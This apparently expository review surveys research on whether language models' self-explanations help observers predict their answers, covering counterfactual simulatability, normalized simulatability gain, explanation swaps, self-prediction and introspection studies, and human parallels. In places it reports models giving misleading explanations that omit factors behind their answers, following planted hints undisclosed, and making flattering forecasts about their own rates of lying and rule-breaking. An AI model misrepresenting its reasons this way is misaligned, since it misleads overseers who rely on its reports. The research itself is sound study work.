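This argument fits the later stages of training better than the first. A model learning to predict text does best by giving "yes" its true probability of 0.7, so that stage alone should preserve the minority view. Later training on approved replies can reward the most popular answer. *The One-Word Census* found that, in open models, such training was the largest step toward the shared answers.

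If a model mostly gives the popular answer, the reason it cites most often may be the usual justification for that kind of choice. Ten replies that all cite experience would then show that people commonly defend hiring decisions by citing experience, and the model might have said the same whatever had led it to choose Tim. The replies would also omit unusual reasons, even when those reasons affected the decision. But this explanation is incomplete, because a model that always gave the most common reason would not vary, and models do vary when a decision is close.

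On Shanahan and colleagues' view, a stated reason belongs to the character in one conversation. They distinguish the characters from the simulator that produces them (the model and its sampling software), which they argue has no beliefs or preferences of its own. If the character in one conversation cites experience and the character in another cites education, they are two different characters and neither has contradicted itself. A character that gave contradictory reasons within one conversation would still be inconsistent.

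The evidence fits a combination of the first and last of these readings better than it fits a crowd. Every run starts by drawing from the same set of probabilities. Once the model has written an answer or a reason, later replies depend on that text and can form a consistent character. A researcher who wants to know whether a character's reason guides its other answers should ask about related cases in the same conversation, and should also insert reasons the model didn't give, to see how much of the consistency comes from the transcript. Estimating what the next user is likely to hear requires starting fresh conversations and counting how often each reason appears.

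## How counterfactual simulatability tests work on models

Counterfactual simulatability is how well an observer who has read an explanation can predict the explainer's answers on related inputs. To measure it, researchers have a model answer a question and explain its answer. They build counterfactual inputs by changing details of the question. An observer, who can be a person or another model, predicts the model's answer to each one, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers then give the model the same inputs in new conversations and score the predictions against its answers.

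Mayne and colleagues describe a case in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to predict from US census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year in 1994. For a white woman who had never married and worked full-time as an executive manager, the model answered yes and named her occupation as the dominant factor. In the counterfactual input, the woman was Black and divorced. A reader of the explanation would expect another yes, because her occupation was the same, but the model answered no. It had not mentioned race or marital status in its explanation. Because both changed, this pair of cases doesn't show which of them mattered.

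The observer has to predict what the model will answer, even if that answer is wrong. An observer who knows a lot about incomes in 1994 could therefore do badly on this test.

### Precision and generality

Chen and colleagues developed the test for free-form explanations in 2023. In one of their examples, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca because the sandwich contains bacon and people in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country, don't commonly eat pork. A reader would infer that GPT-4 would also describe pork belly as hard to find there, but when the researchers asked whether it was, GPT-4 answered no.

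The researchers had language models write ten follow-up questions for each explanation of this kind. Human annotators then decided whether the explanation, together with the original question and answer, entailed an answer to each follow-up, using common sense to fill gaps. If a model explains that omnivores can use chopsticks, it should also answer that pigs can, because pigs are omnivores. If it explains only that omnivores can eat meat, annotators can't infer its answer about pigs and chopsticks, and they marked such questions as unsimulatable. About 59% of the follow-ups were simulatable, and the researchers discarded the rest.

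They scored each explanation on two measures:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbf{1}[h(x') = o(x')]$$

$$\text{generality} = 1 - \frac{1}{|C^*|(|C^*|-1)}\sum_{x' \neq x''} \alpha(x',x'')$$

Here $C^*$ is the set of simulatable follow-ups, $h(x')$ is the answer the observer infers, $o(x')$ is the model's actual answer, and $\alpha$ is the similarity between two follow-ups. Precision is the share of inferences that are right. If six of ten follow-ups are simulatable and the observer is right about five of those six, precision is 5/6, or 0.83. Generality is one minus the average similarity between the follow-ups, so it is higher when an explanation lets the observer infer answers to a wider range of questions. For example, "Humans do not eat meat" is more general than "Muslims do not eat pork".

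Explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of 77% to 84% on yes-or-no questions of general knowledge, and 85% to 93% when the models chose the more helpful of two replies. To check the method, the researchers also made models defend answers they had rejected, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. Precision was almost uncorrelated with how plausible people found an explanation (0.01), and it was also unrelated to generality.

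A precision of 80% is hard to judge. Guessing would get 50% on yes-or-no questions, and an observer who knew the subject might get 75% without reading any explanation. Chen and colleagues did not measure how well observers did without the explanations, so their figures don't show how much the explanations helped.

Some follow-ups also test a model's world knowledge instead of its consistency. One of the sample questions that Chen and colleagues gave the question-writing models was whether a bee hummingbird could balance a scale with a pea on it. The answer was no, because the bird weighs about two grams and the pea about one. The follow-up was whether a pea could balance a dollar bill. Mayne and colleagues object that the observer can't work out the model's answer from the explanation without also knowing how much the model thinks a dollar bill weighs. A model that believed a bill weighed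 three grams would answer no, and the test would count this against its explanation even though its reasoning was consistent.

Chen and colleagues knew about this problem. They told annotators to use ordinary human knowledge wherever the explanation left a gap, because checking the model's beliefs for every question would have taken too long.

### Measuring what the explanation adds

Mayne and colleagues compared each observer's accuracy with and without the explanation. The difference is the simulatability gain, a measure from earlier research:

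$$\text{simulatability gain} = \text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}$$

If observers already predict a model well without its explanations, the gain can't be large. Normalized simulatability gain (NSG) therefore divides the gain by the largest improvement possible:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

An NSG of 1 means observers predict perfectly once they have the explanations. At 0 the explanations make no difference, and below 0 they make predictions worse. Explanations by Claude Haiku 4.5 raised accuracy by 7.5 percentage points, and those by Claude Opus 4.5 raised it by 7.4. But Opus was easier to predict without explanations, which left less room for improvement, so its NSG was higher (28.4% versus 26.8%).

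The researchers tested 18 models on seven datasets. Six consisted of records about people, and the models had to predict heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, income, whether an employee would leave, or whether a bank customer would open a term deposit. The seventh contained dilemmas about self-driving cars. For the six prediction tasks, the researchers paired each record with another from the same dataset that differed in at most two features, rather than having a model invent follow-ups, to avoid questions like the one about the dollar bill. They used 1,000 pairs from each dataset. Five models served as observers, including four of the 18 being tested.

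The table gives average results for some of the models. "Highly misleading" is the share of explanations after which all five observers predicted the wrong answer.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | Highly misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
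| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |

Explanations improved predictions for all 18 models, with NSG between 11.0% and 36.5%. For the best models, they reduced the observers' errors by about a third. Larger Qwen models scored higher than smaller ones, but size made no consistent difference among the commercial models. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, scored highest.

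NSG varied more by subject than by model. It averaged 42.8% for diabetes and 6.0% for the self-driving car dilemmas. For Gemma 3 12B, NSG on the dilemmas was −30.4%, meaning observers predicted its choices better without reading its explanations.

### Explanations that mislead every observer

With explanations, observers were wrong about 18% of the time for most of the larger models. If their errors had been independent, all five would have been wrong together about 0.02% of the time. They were all wrong roughly 7% of the time, so they were making the same mistakes. That 7% includes cases in which the observers were already wrong before reading the explanation, so the explanations did not cause all of these mistakes.

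One of these cases is the GPT-5.2 dilemma in which the model cited a principle of inaction but let the men die in both versions. The model had to choose between the people in a self-driving car and pedestrians crossing on a red signal. Its explanation also included the principle that pedestrians deserve strong protection even if they are crossing illegally. Both principles counted against swerving into the pedestrians, whether they were men or women, but GPT-5.2 swerved when they were men. Its explanation may have left out a preference for saving women, although a single reversal could also be chance.

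The wider results don't suggest that models systematically hide social bias. In the income task, misleading explanations were more common when the two records differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in race, sex or age, so the executive manager whose predicted income changed along with her race and marital status was not typical. Mayne and colleagues think most misleading explanations occur because it is hard to describe how the important factors combine.

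### People as observers

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested human observers as well as models. Twenty-eight people read yes-or-no questions with GPT-4's answers and predicted how it would answer follow-up questions. They then made their predictions again with GPT-4's explanations available.

With the explanations, people's accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, an NSG of about 5%. This is a net improvement of 14 predictions out of 700, which could be due to chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Because the explanations always came second, practice may also have contributed to both increases.

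Participants' comments show how an explanation can help or mislead. People predicted well when GPT-4 had stated a rule that also covered the follow-up question. For example, after GPT-4 mentioned a program that gives eligible students free or cheaper lunches, one participant correctly concluded that few students are guaranteed lunch at school. But some people abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail. One read that mail carriers' work was less dangerous than some other jobs and wrongly inferred how GPT-4 would answer a question about police officers.

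Model observers seemed to benefit much more from explanations. Accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. However, these models could decline to guess. On one type of question, the weaker model scored only 40.5% without explanations, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Declined guesses probably counted as errors, so explanations may have raised the scores partly by making the models guess more often.

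It is also uncertain whether models can stand in for human observers. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. In Hong and Roth's study, a model's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time. The tasks differed, in that Chen and colleagues' annotators judged what an explanation logically implied, whereas Hong and Roth's participants had to guess even if nothing followed from the explanation.

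### Reasoning, explanations and highlighted text

Explanations of a model's answer can also come from feature attribution methods, which change parts of an input and measure how the output responds to find which parts influenced the answer. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared these measurements with models' own written explanations. They turned the measurements into plain sentences, such as a statement that the model mainly relied on a certain sentence in the passage. Three small open models answered questions about short passages, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to a different question about the same passage.

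The next table gives the range across the three models for the change in exactly correct predictions.

| What the observer read | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The model's step-by-step reasoning | +18.4 to +24.0 |
| The most influential sentence | +9.9 to +16.9 |
| The most influential sentence and words | +8.1 to +8.9 |
| An explanation written after the answer | +2.8 to +4.5 |
| Influential text, rewritten by a model to read better | +1.7 to +2.4 |
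| The most influential word | −1.1 to +0.6 |

Step-by-step reasoning was by far the most useful, but it may have helped more by giving away answers than by stating reasons from which GPT-5 mini could work them out. One follow-up question was about when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without the reasoning, GPT-5 mini predicted that the model would answer 1890. With the reasoning, in which the model wrote that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but not an Eastern one, GPT-5 mini correctly predicted that the model would give no answer.

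Mayne and colleagues found the opposite for the Qwen 3 models. The short explanations the models wrote for users had a higher NSG than their reasoning, which was more than five times as long. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Hong and Roth, who studied both people and models, found a clear difference between the two kinds of explanation.

Much of this disagreement probably comes from differences in the follow-up questions. When the next question is about the same passage, reasoning that goes through the passage is likely to help. When it is about another patient or employee, facts about the first one are less useful, and the observer needs to know which factors matter most in the model's decisions. A short explanation that lists them is more useful than hundreds of words of reasoning. The models in Mayne and colleagues' study had to name their most important factors, which may also have helped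 the observer.

### How inputs and baselines change the result

NSG depends on how much the counterfactual input differs from the original. Mayne and colleagues tested one model on pairs of records with up to one, three or five differences. NSG fell as the number of differences rose, so an explanation of one decision helped less in predicting the model's decisions on less similar records.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models to produce reasoning that helped an observer model predict their answers. When the original question contained a planted hint, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X", and the counterfactual input left it out, training raised the observer's score by about 35 points. When the counterfactual inputs were varied questions on related topics, the observer's accuracy rose by only 2 points.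 The two scores are on different scales, because the hint score balances detecting a hint's influence against raising false alarms. Even so, training a model to disclose that it followed a hint is clearly easier than making its reasoning a good general guide to its answers.

A high NSG can also result from training the model to behave as it says it will. *Self-CTRL* (2026) used NSG to study a model's explanations of when it refuses requests. Training the model's explanations improved NSG, training its behavior made it safer, and training both gave the best combination.

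Explanations look more useful when the observer is weaker. In Mayne and colleagues' study, explanations raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy as an observer from 65.0% to 76.9% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 79.4% to 84.2%. The NSG, which is the share of the observer's errors that explanations removed, was 34% for Qwen and 23% for Gemini.

Observers also have habits that explanations can correct. When the model's answer stayed the same, the five observers wrongly predicted a different answer 17% to 39% of the time without explanations, and 12% to 20% of the time with them. The model observers in Hong and Roth's study tended to repeat the model's first answer, and explanations usually made them do so less often. A useful baseline would be a rule that always predicts the same answer as before. If observers with explanations can't beat that rule, the explanations may only be correcting a bad habit.

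The baseline also depends on what the observer already knows about the model. In Mayne and colleagues' main experiment, observers without the explanation still saw the model's first answer. When the researchers hid this answer too, the improvement from seeing the answer and explanation together was largest for Qwen 3 0.6B, which had the lowest NSG in the main experiment. This model gave the same answer to nearly every question in a dataset, so observers could learn most of what they needed from a single answer.

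A model observer may hardly use the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, had language models predict how other programs had classified texts such as film reviews. The programs had misclassified half of the test texts, so an observer that always gave the correct label would have scored 50%. On several datasets, observers scored above 70% given only a description of the task and the names of the labels. They must therefore have matched at least 40% of the programs' errors without any information about the programs. Explanations added little, probably because the observers mostly solved the task themselves.

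Replacing the labels with names like "Class_1" prevented this, but the highest-scoring explanations were then ones that only revealed which label was which and contained nothing about how the program worked. Poché and colleagues recommend including such an explanation as a baseline, testing more cases in which the program makes mistakes, and using several models as observers.

### The noise ceiling

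All these scores also depend on how much the model's answers vary from run to run. Suppose a model gives its more common answer to each counterfactual input 90% of the time. An observer who always predicts that answer will be right 90% of the time on average. No observer can expect to do better than this limit, which is called the noise ceiling.

If accuracy is 0.70 without explanations and 0.78 with them, NSG is 0.08/0.30, or 0.27. That calculation assumes that an observer could reach an accuracy of 1. Measured against the ceiling, the score is higher:

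$$\frac{0.78 - 0.70}{0.90 - 0.70} = 0.40$$

In this example, even an explanation that let the observer predict as well as possible would have an NSG of only 0.67.

Mayne and colleagues drew one output for each input in their main experiment, so an unlikely output still counted as the model's answer. For two models, they also ran the counterfactual inputs repeatedly and calculated the highest NSG that any observer could reach, which was 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The models' measured scores were 35.6% and 34.9%, or 46% and 38% of those maximums. Random variation therefore explains about a third of Qwen's distance from a perfect score and about a seventh of Gemma's.

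The model may also be explaining an answer it rarely gives. Suppose it picks Tim over Arya in 90% of runs, and still does so when the counterfactual input changes only an irrelevant detail. Its two answers will match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), so an observer who expects the same answer will score below the noise ceiling of 90%. When the model happens to pick Arya first, its explanation may be an accurate account of that run, but it will lead the observer to expect Arya again.

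A model's explanation can also correctly describe its choice as arbitrary. In another dilemma, GPT-5.2 explained that both outcomes were equally bad and that it had chosen one "arbitrarily". Someone who believed this would expect it to choose each option about half the time. The test can't give credit for that prediction, because it compares a single predicted answer with a single output. Mayne and colleagues suggest sampling both the model and the observer repeatedly and comparing how often they give each answer.

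A few runs per input are not enough to estimate the ceiling. If a model's answers are evenly split between two options, the more common answer in five runs will make up 69% of them on average, because one answer always appears at least three times. With thirty runs, the average is 57%, closer to the true 50%.

Repeating the counterfactual answers doesn't show whether the model would give the same reason again. If the model gives Tim's experience as its reason for choosing him in six runs and his education in four, an observer who reads one explanation will see only one of these reasons. NSG averages the usefulness of single explanations over many questions, so it doesn't measure how stable a model's reasons are.

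Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, reduced the effect of chance by drawing 30 responses to every version of a prompt. In 26 of 30 responses to one prompt, Gemma 3 27B misstated which numbers a short piece of code could produce. When the researchers renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made this mistake in only 1 of 30. Observers had to predict whether such an edit would change the model's behavior. The researchers counted an edit as changing the behavior if it moved the behavior's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the rate moved by at most 15. They left out edits in between, so random variation rarely decided which prediction was right, but the test also excluded moderate influences.

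Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to explain their own behavior. These explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong. The researchers don't know how well an ideal observer could do on their test. Even when an edit has a large and reliable effect, it may be impossible to predict without running the model.

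## Whether a model's explanation is about that model

An explanation can help a reader predict a model's answers even if it contains nothing specific to that model. Suppose a model predicts that a patient has heart disease and explains that chest pain during exercise is a strong warning sign. A reader will expect the same answer for other patients with that symptom, and will usually be right, because most models and doctors would give that answer. The explanation is general medical knowledge, so it would help about as much in predicting a different model.

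Observers tend to expect a model's answer to change more often than it does. Any text defending the first answer, whoever wrote it, might correct this tendency, so even an uninformative explanation may help them predict the model's answers.

### Swapping in another model's explanation

Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation shown to the observers with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer to the same question. They excluded observers from either family, since models might favor text from their own family. If explanations contained only general knowledge, the swap should not affect NSG, which measures what share of the possible improvement in prediction the explanations deliver.

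The table gives NSG for the top three models in each family. Some differences are off by 0.1 because of rounding.

| Model family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

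Self-explanations were more useful than other models' explanations in all five families, and none of the differences is probably due to chance. But the other models' explanations gave 88% to 95% of the same benefit. Without explanations, observers were wrong in a little over a quarter of cases, so a self-explanation's advantage is at most about one extra correct prediction per hundred.

Part of this advantage could come from written reasoning. A model that reasons before it answers can copy points from that reasoning into its explanation, and another model has no access to them. The Gemma 3 models don't reason in this way and still had an advantage, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence of introspection. However, they randomly varied whether the answer or the explanation came first, and when the explanation came first, it could have shaped the answer, much as reasoning does.

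The other models also had no chance to learn about the tested model, since each had only explained its own answer. A model that had studied a hundred of the tested model's decisions might have written a better explanation than the tested model did. Because every swap was between model families, the results don't show whether Claude Sonnet's explanations would work just as well for Claude Opus. The self-explanations therefore contain something specific to the model or its family, but a model from another family might be able to learn it too.

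### Predicting one's own answers

The swap adapts a method from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), but that method, unlike the swap, lets the outsider learn about the model it predicts. The researchers fine-tuned (further trained) one model on 30,000 questions about how it would respond to various prompts, and a second model on the same kind and number of facts about the first. If the first model still predicts its own behavior better, it may have privileged access, which is information about itself that an observer can't get from its behavior.

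The questions were simple, and the models had to answer them without writing out any reasoning. For example, a model had to predict the second character of the reply it would give if asked to continue the words "Near the summits of Mount". If it would have written "Fuji", the correct answer was "u".

Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own replies correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on its own replies, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o's. Training GPT-4o on more examples did not raise its accuracy on Llama's replies much above 35%.

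Next, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behavior by training it on 1,000 replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training included no questions about GPT-4o itself. On prompts where its replies had changed, its predictions of its own replies matched the new ones 35.4% of the time and the old ones 21.7%. They suggested that the model simulates itself, working out its reply internally and then reading off the second character.

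That would also explain why the models failed on long replies. They could not predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, or whether their film review would be positive. The advantage also disappeared when models predicted whether they would change an answer after a user asked, "Are you sure?" Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%.

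Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found that newer models, without special training, predicted their own behavior better on average than other models did (p = 0.021). The tasks included predicting a particular word in a reply and which side of an ethical dilemma the model would choose after reasoning. But the other models had not learned anything about the model they were predicting, so this result is weaker evidence of privileged access than a comparison with a model trained to predict it would be.

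Both studies measured predictions of answers rather than stated reasons. A model may correctly predict that it would write "Fuji" and still be unable to explain why it would write that.

### Forecasts across many situations

Blandfort and Pawar tested a different kind of self-knowledge. They asked models to predict how often they would behave in a certain way in different situations, then correlated the predictions with the measured rates. They tested twelve models, counting three twice because those ran both with and without reasoning. The nine evaluations covered behaviors such as demographic bias, lying under pressure and breaking rules while carrying out a task. One measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when a user objected, separately for each academic subject.

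| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with behavior |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, shown its own record in other situations | 0.19 |
| A separate model, shown the same record | 0.28 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The same, but asked about "capable AI agents in general" | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves from the exact questions, averaged | 0.35 |
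| Other models' measured behavior, averaged | 0.53 |

With the exact test questions, the difference between asking about the model itself (0.24) and about AI agents in general (0.28) could be chance. The average of other models' predictions about themselves did better still, at 0.35, probably in part because averaging cancels some of the errors in separate predictions. In a comparison without averaging, a model's predictions about itself correlated almost as well with other models' behavior (0.25) as with its own (0.27).

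How much the models' behavior differed depended on the test. On a test of general capability, only about 4% of the reliable variation between situations was specific to one model, so self-knowledge could add hardly anything. On tests of whether models followed a company's policies while doing a task, the figure was as high as 97%. But those tasks involved long interactions and the models saw only the starting point, which would make prediction difficult even for a model that knew itself well.

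Asking models about themselves also made their predictions more flattering. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. When they saw the exact questions, the gap was 9 points. On the capability test, where a high score is good, asking about the model itself raised the predictions. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give up a correct answer under pressure, whatever the subject. The researchers chose the comparison with AI agents in general after seeing the test results, so its results are less certain than those of the comparisons they had planned.

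Larger models were not detectably better at describing themselves. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models learn how AI assistants behave from text about AI assistants, and that nothing in their training rewards them for keeping track of their own tendencies.

### Why both results can hold

In the explanation swap, a model explained its decision about a case it had been given, and the observers predicted its decision about another that differed in at most two features. In the forecasting study, a model had to estimate rates over many situations. Suppose a model reads two CVs and chooses Tim because of his experience. Whatever makes experience count is active while the model processes the CVs, which are still in its context when it explains the choice. To predict how often it would choose the more experienced candidate across a hundred different jobs, it would need information about decisions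 it is not making.

Blandfort and Pawar propose a similar account. While a model processes a prompt, its internal activity can contain what it will do on that prompt. How often it does something across situations emerges only as it handles them one after another, so no single computation contains that rate. A person might estimate the rate from memories of past decisions, but a model in a fresh conversation has none.

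The topics may matter too. A forecast of how often a model will lie reflects well or badly on that model, while few of the predictions about heart disease or bank customers do. The pressure to give a flattering answer was therefore probably much stronger in the forecasting study.

The results also differ less than they first appear to, since both studies suggest that models' accounts of themselves are mostly general, perhaps with a small part specific to the model. In the swap, about nine tenths of the benefit did not depend on which model wrote the explanation. In the forecasting study, predictions from the exact questions still had a correlation of 0.12 with a model's behavior after the researchers accounted for other models' average behavior. Even that remaining correlation may include general knowledge that the average did not capture.

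### Reading the same case in the same way

An explanation can be specific to a model without coming from introspection. Suppose a model gives unusual weight to age when it reads medical records, and it predicts heart disease mainly because the patient is 70. When someone asks why, the model processes the same record again with the same parameters, again gives age unusual weight, and cites it. This explanation is correct, and more useful than one from a model that gives more weight to cholesterol. But the model produced it by reading the record the same way twice, without examining how it had reached its answer.

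*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly attributes the advantage in self-prediction to a model's access to its own learned abstractions, and holds that the results don't demonstrate any awareness of how the model processes information. It also describes an argument that models predict each other better the more similar they are. Since a model is most similar to itself, it would have an advantage even without a special way of looking inward.

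*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) controlled for the similarity between models. It compared models' judgments, such as whether a sentence was grammatical, with the probabilities the models assigned to the sentences. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, a model's judgments tracked its own probabilities no better than other models' judgments did.

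In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that privileged access is necessary for introspection but not sufficient. A model uses its internal states to classify a film review as positive, but the classification is not a report about those states. To introspect in their sense, a model must also represent something about its own states, such as the fact that it guessed an answer. If Binder and colleagues' models simulated their own replies, they had privileged access but may not have met this second condition.

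Some apparent successes don't require privileged access. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, Llama 3.1 8B read short descriptions of actions and learned from examples to predict labels computed from its internal activity as it read. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the input alone, before the model had processed it, and these classifiers matched or beat the model's accuracy. The model could therefore have relied on the content of the sentences instead of detecting its own activity.

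Transcripts alone can't show how a model produced an explanation. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) considers a model whose explanation omits something known to have changed its answer. The computation that produced the explanation may not have used that cause, or may have used it without naming it. The text would be the same in both cases, so researchers would have to examine the model's internal activity to tell which happened.

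A further swap could show whether asking a model about itself adds anything. Researchers could show a model a patient's record, tell it that another model had predicted heart disease, and ask it to explain that model's prediction. They would then test how well the explanation predicts the explaining model's own answers about similar patients. If it worked as well as a self-explanation, the advantage would come from how the model reads records rather than from being asked about itself.

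The two accounts also differ on which causes a model should be able to report. If a model explains its choice between two CVs by rereading them, it may find Tim's experience relevant again, but it has no reason to mention that his CV came first, even if the order determined the choice. Rereading should therefore be more reliable for identifying causes that look like reasons than for identifying the irrelevant influences that paraphrase tests expose.

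### Training models to explain themselves

Researchers have tried to improve self-explanations by training models on the results of experiments. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: A", and recorded how its answer changed when they removed the hint. They then trained the model to predict whether its answer would change and what the new answer would be.

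Without training, Qwen got both parts right only 8.9% of the time. It predicted that its answer would change in 8.6% of cases, but the answer changed in about half. After training, Qwen got both parts right 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for Llama 3.1 8B trained on the same facts about Qwen.

In another task, models described what kinds of text activate particular features inside Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3.1 8B's descriptions of its own features matched reference descriptions better than those of an unrelated model, Qwen3-8B, but no better than those of two close relatives. On a scale from 0 to 100 for how well the descriptions matched, Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. The relatives, Llama 3 8B and a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to follow instructions, scored 77.0 and 77.1.

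The advantage may also be limited to narrow tasks. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, but used thousands of varied behaviors instead of a single kind of hint. Each model learned to predict how edits to a prompt would affect its own behavior and, separately, the other model's. For each target model, the other model's predictions were as good as the target's own. They suggest that the self-prediction advantage may be fragile, or that both models were still learning the target's general habits and needed more training before an advantage could appear.

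Another difficulty is that training can change the behavior a model is learning to describe. When Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behavior, the models' predictions improved, but their behavior also changed, so they were partly describing how they used to behave.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, avoided this problem for explanations of single answers. They trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of its original behavior, with a penalty to limit changes in that behavior, but it still changed somewhat. For example, the model might originally have answered A with a hint and B without it, but after training answer B either way. The correct explanation would then be that removing the hint makes no difference, while the explanation in the training data was that it would change the answer from A to B.

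In such conflicts, the model's explanations matched its current behavior 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral verdicts on Reddit posts, and 63% for refusals of requests. For the Reddit posts, the researchers varied whether the story was in the first or third person, and for the requests, they varied the user's stated role. Without the penalty, the explanations matched the original behavior better than the current behavior. When the researchers trained Qwen on explanations of Llama's behavior instead of its own, Qwen's explanations still matched its own behavior better than Llama's, though their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%.

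The effect extended to newly learned behavior. The researchers taught the model to answer nonsense questions with invented words, without giving it explanations of those answers. It correctly predicted the effect of removing a hint for 90.5% of the nonsense questions it had trained on and 79.8% of new ones.

Guo and colleagues also copied internal activity from one run of the model into another and measured how this shifted the model's answer and its explanation. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 for the model trained without the penalty. The answer and the explanation therefore seem to depend on much of the same internal activity. But the researchers copied activity from the part of the text that contained the original question, which the model reads both when it answers and when it explains. One would also expect a strong correlation if the model simply read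 the question the same way both times.

In these experiments, the researchers named the possible cause, and the model only had to predict the effect of removing it. To give a useful reason, a model has to identify the cause itself. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain themselves, then tested whether the models correctly attributed their answers to hints. Training raised accuracy from 59% to 68% for a large Qwen model but did not improve it for Qwen3-8B. Claude Opus 4.8, which had only read the large model's conversations, scored 64%.

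## Whether people's reasons predict what they do next

Psychologists compared people's accounts of their own choices with outsiders' guesses almost fifty years before researchers swapped explanations between models. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) described a series of small experiments in which they changed one part of a situation, measured the effect of the change, and asked people what had influenced them.

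In one experiment, 152 students read an extract from a novel in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to the emotional impact that students reported, but 86% of those who read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted that it would have.

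In another study, 52 shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was best. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked directly, nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them.

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people answer questions about their reasons by judging which causes are plausible, using theories they share with others in their culture. If so, an outsider who knows only the outline of the situation should give much the same answer. Nisbett and Bellows tested this with a woman's long application file for a job as a counselor at a crisis center. They varied whether the file described her as attractive, as an excellent student, as having spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, and as having been in a serious car accident. They also varied whether participants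 expected to meet her.

Participants rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each detail had affected their ratings. Outsiders, who never saw the file, answered only general questions, such as how someone's attractiveness would affect how much they liked her. The table gives the correlations between the average answers.

| Judgment | Participants' reports and outsiders' guesses | Participants' reports and true effects |
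|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy toward clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

### When participants and outsiders are both right

A match with outsiders' guesses doesn't show that people's accounts are wrong. The match was closest for intelligence, where both groups were right, and outsiders' guesses correlated at 0.98 with the true effects. Most people know that a good academic record makes someone seem intelligent, and the participants' ratings followed that rule. The evidence that people's accounts were wrong for the other three judgments comes from the last column of the table.

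A match between participants' explanations and outsiders' guesses also does not show that participants lacked access to their reasons. A driver who says she stopped because the light changed gives the same explanation a bystander would, but she may also remember seeing the light and deciding to stop. Nisbett and Wilson argued that a report is evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than outsiders' guesses. This is a sensible standard of proof, but a report that fails to meet it may still come from awareness.

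Averages can also hide what individuals know. Suppose the spilled coffee made half the participants like the applicant more and the other half like her less, and each of them reported this correctly. The average report would be "no effect", and outsiders who all guessed "no effect" would match it without knowing anything about any participant. Each participant read only one version of the file, so the researchers could not measure the effect of the coffee on any one person.

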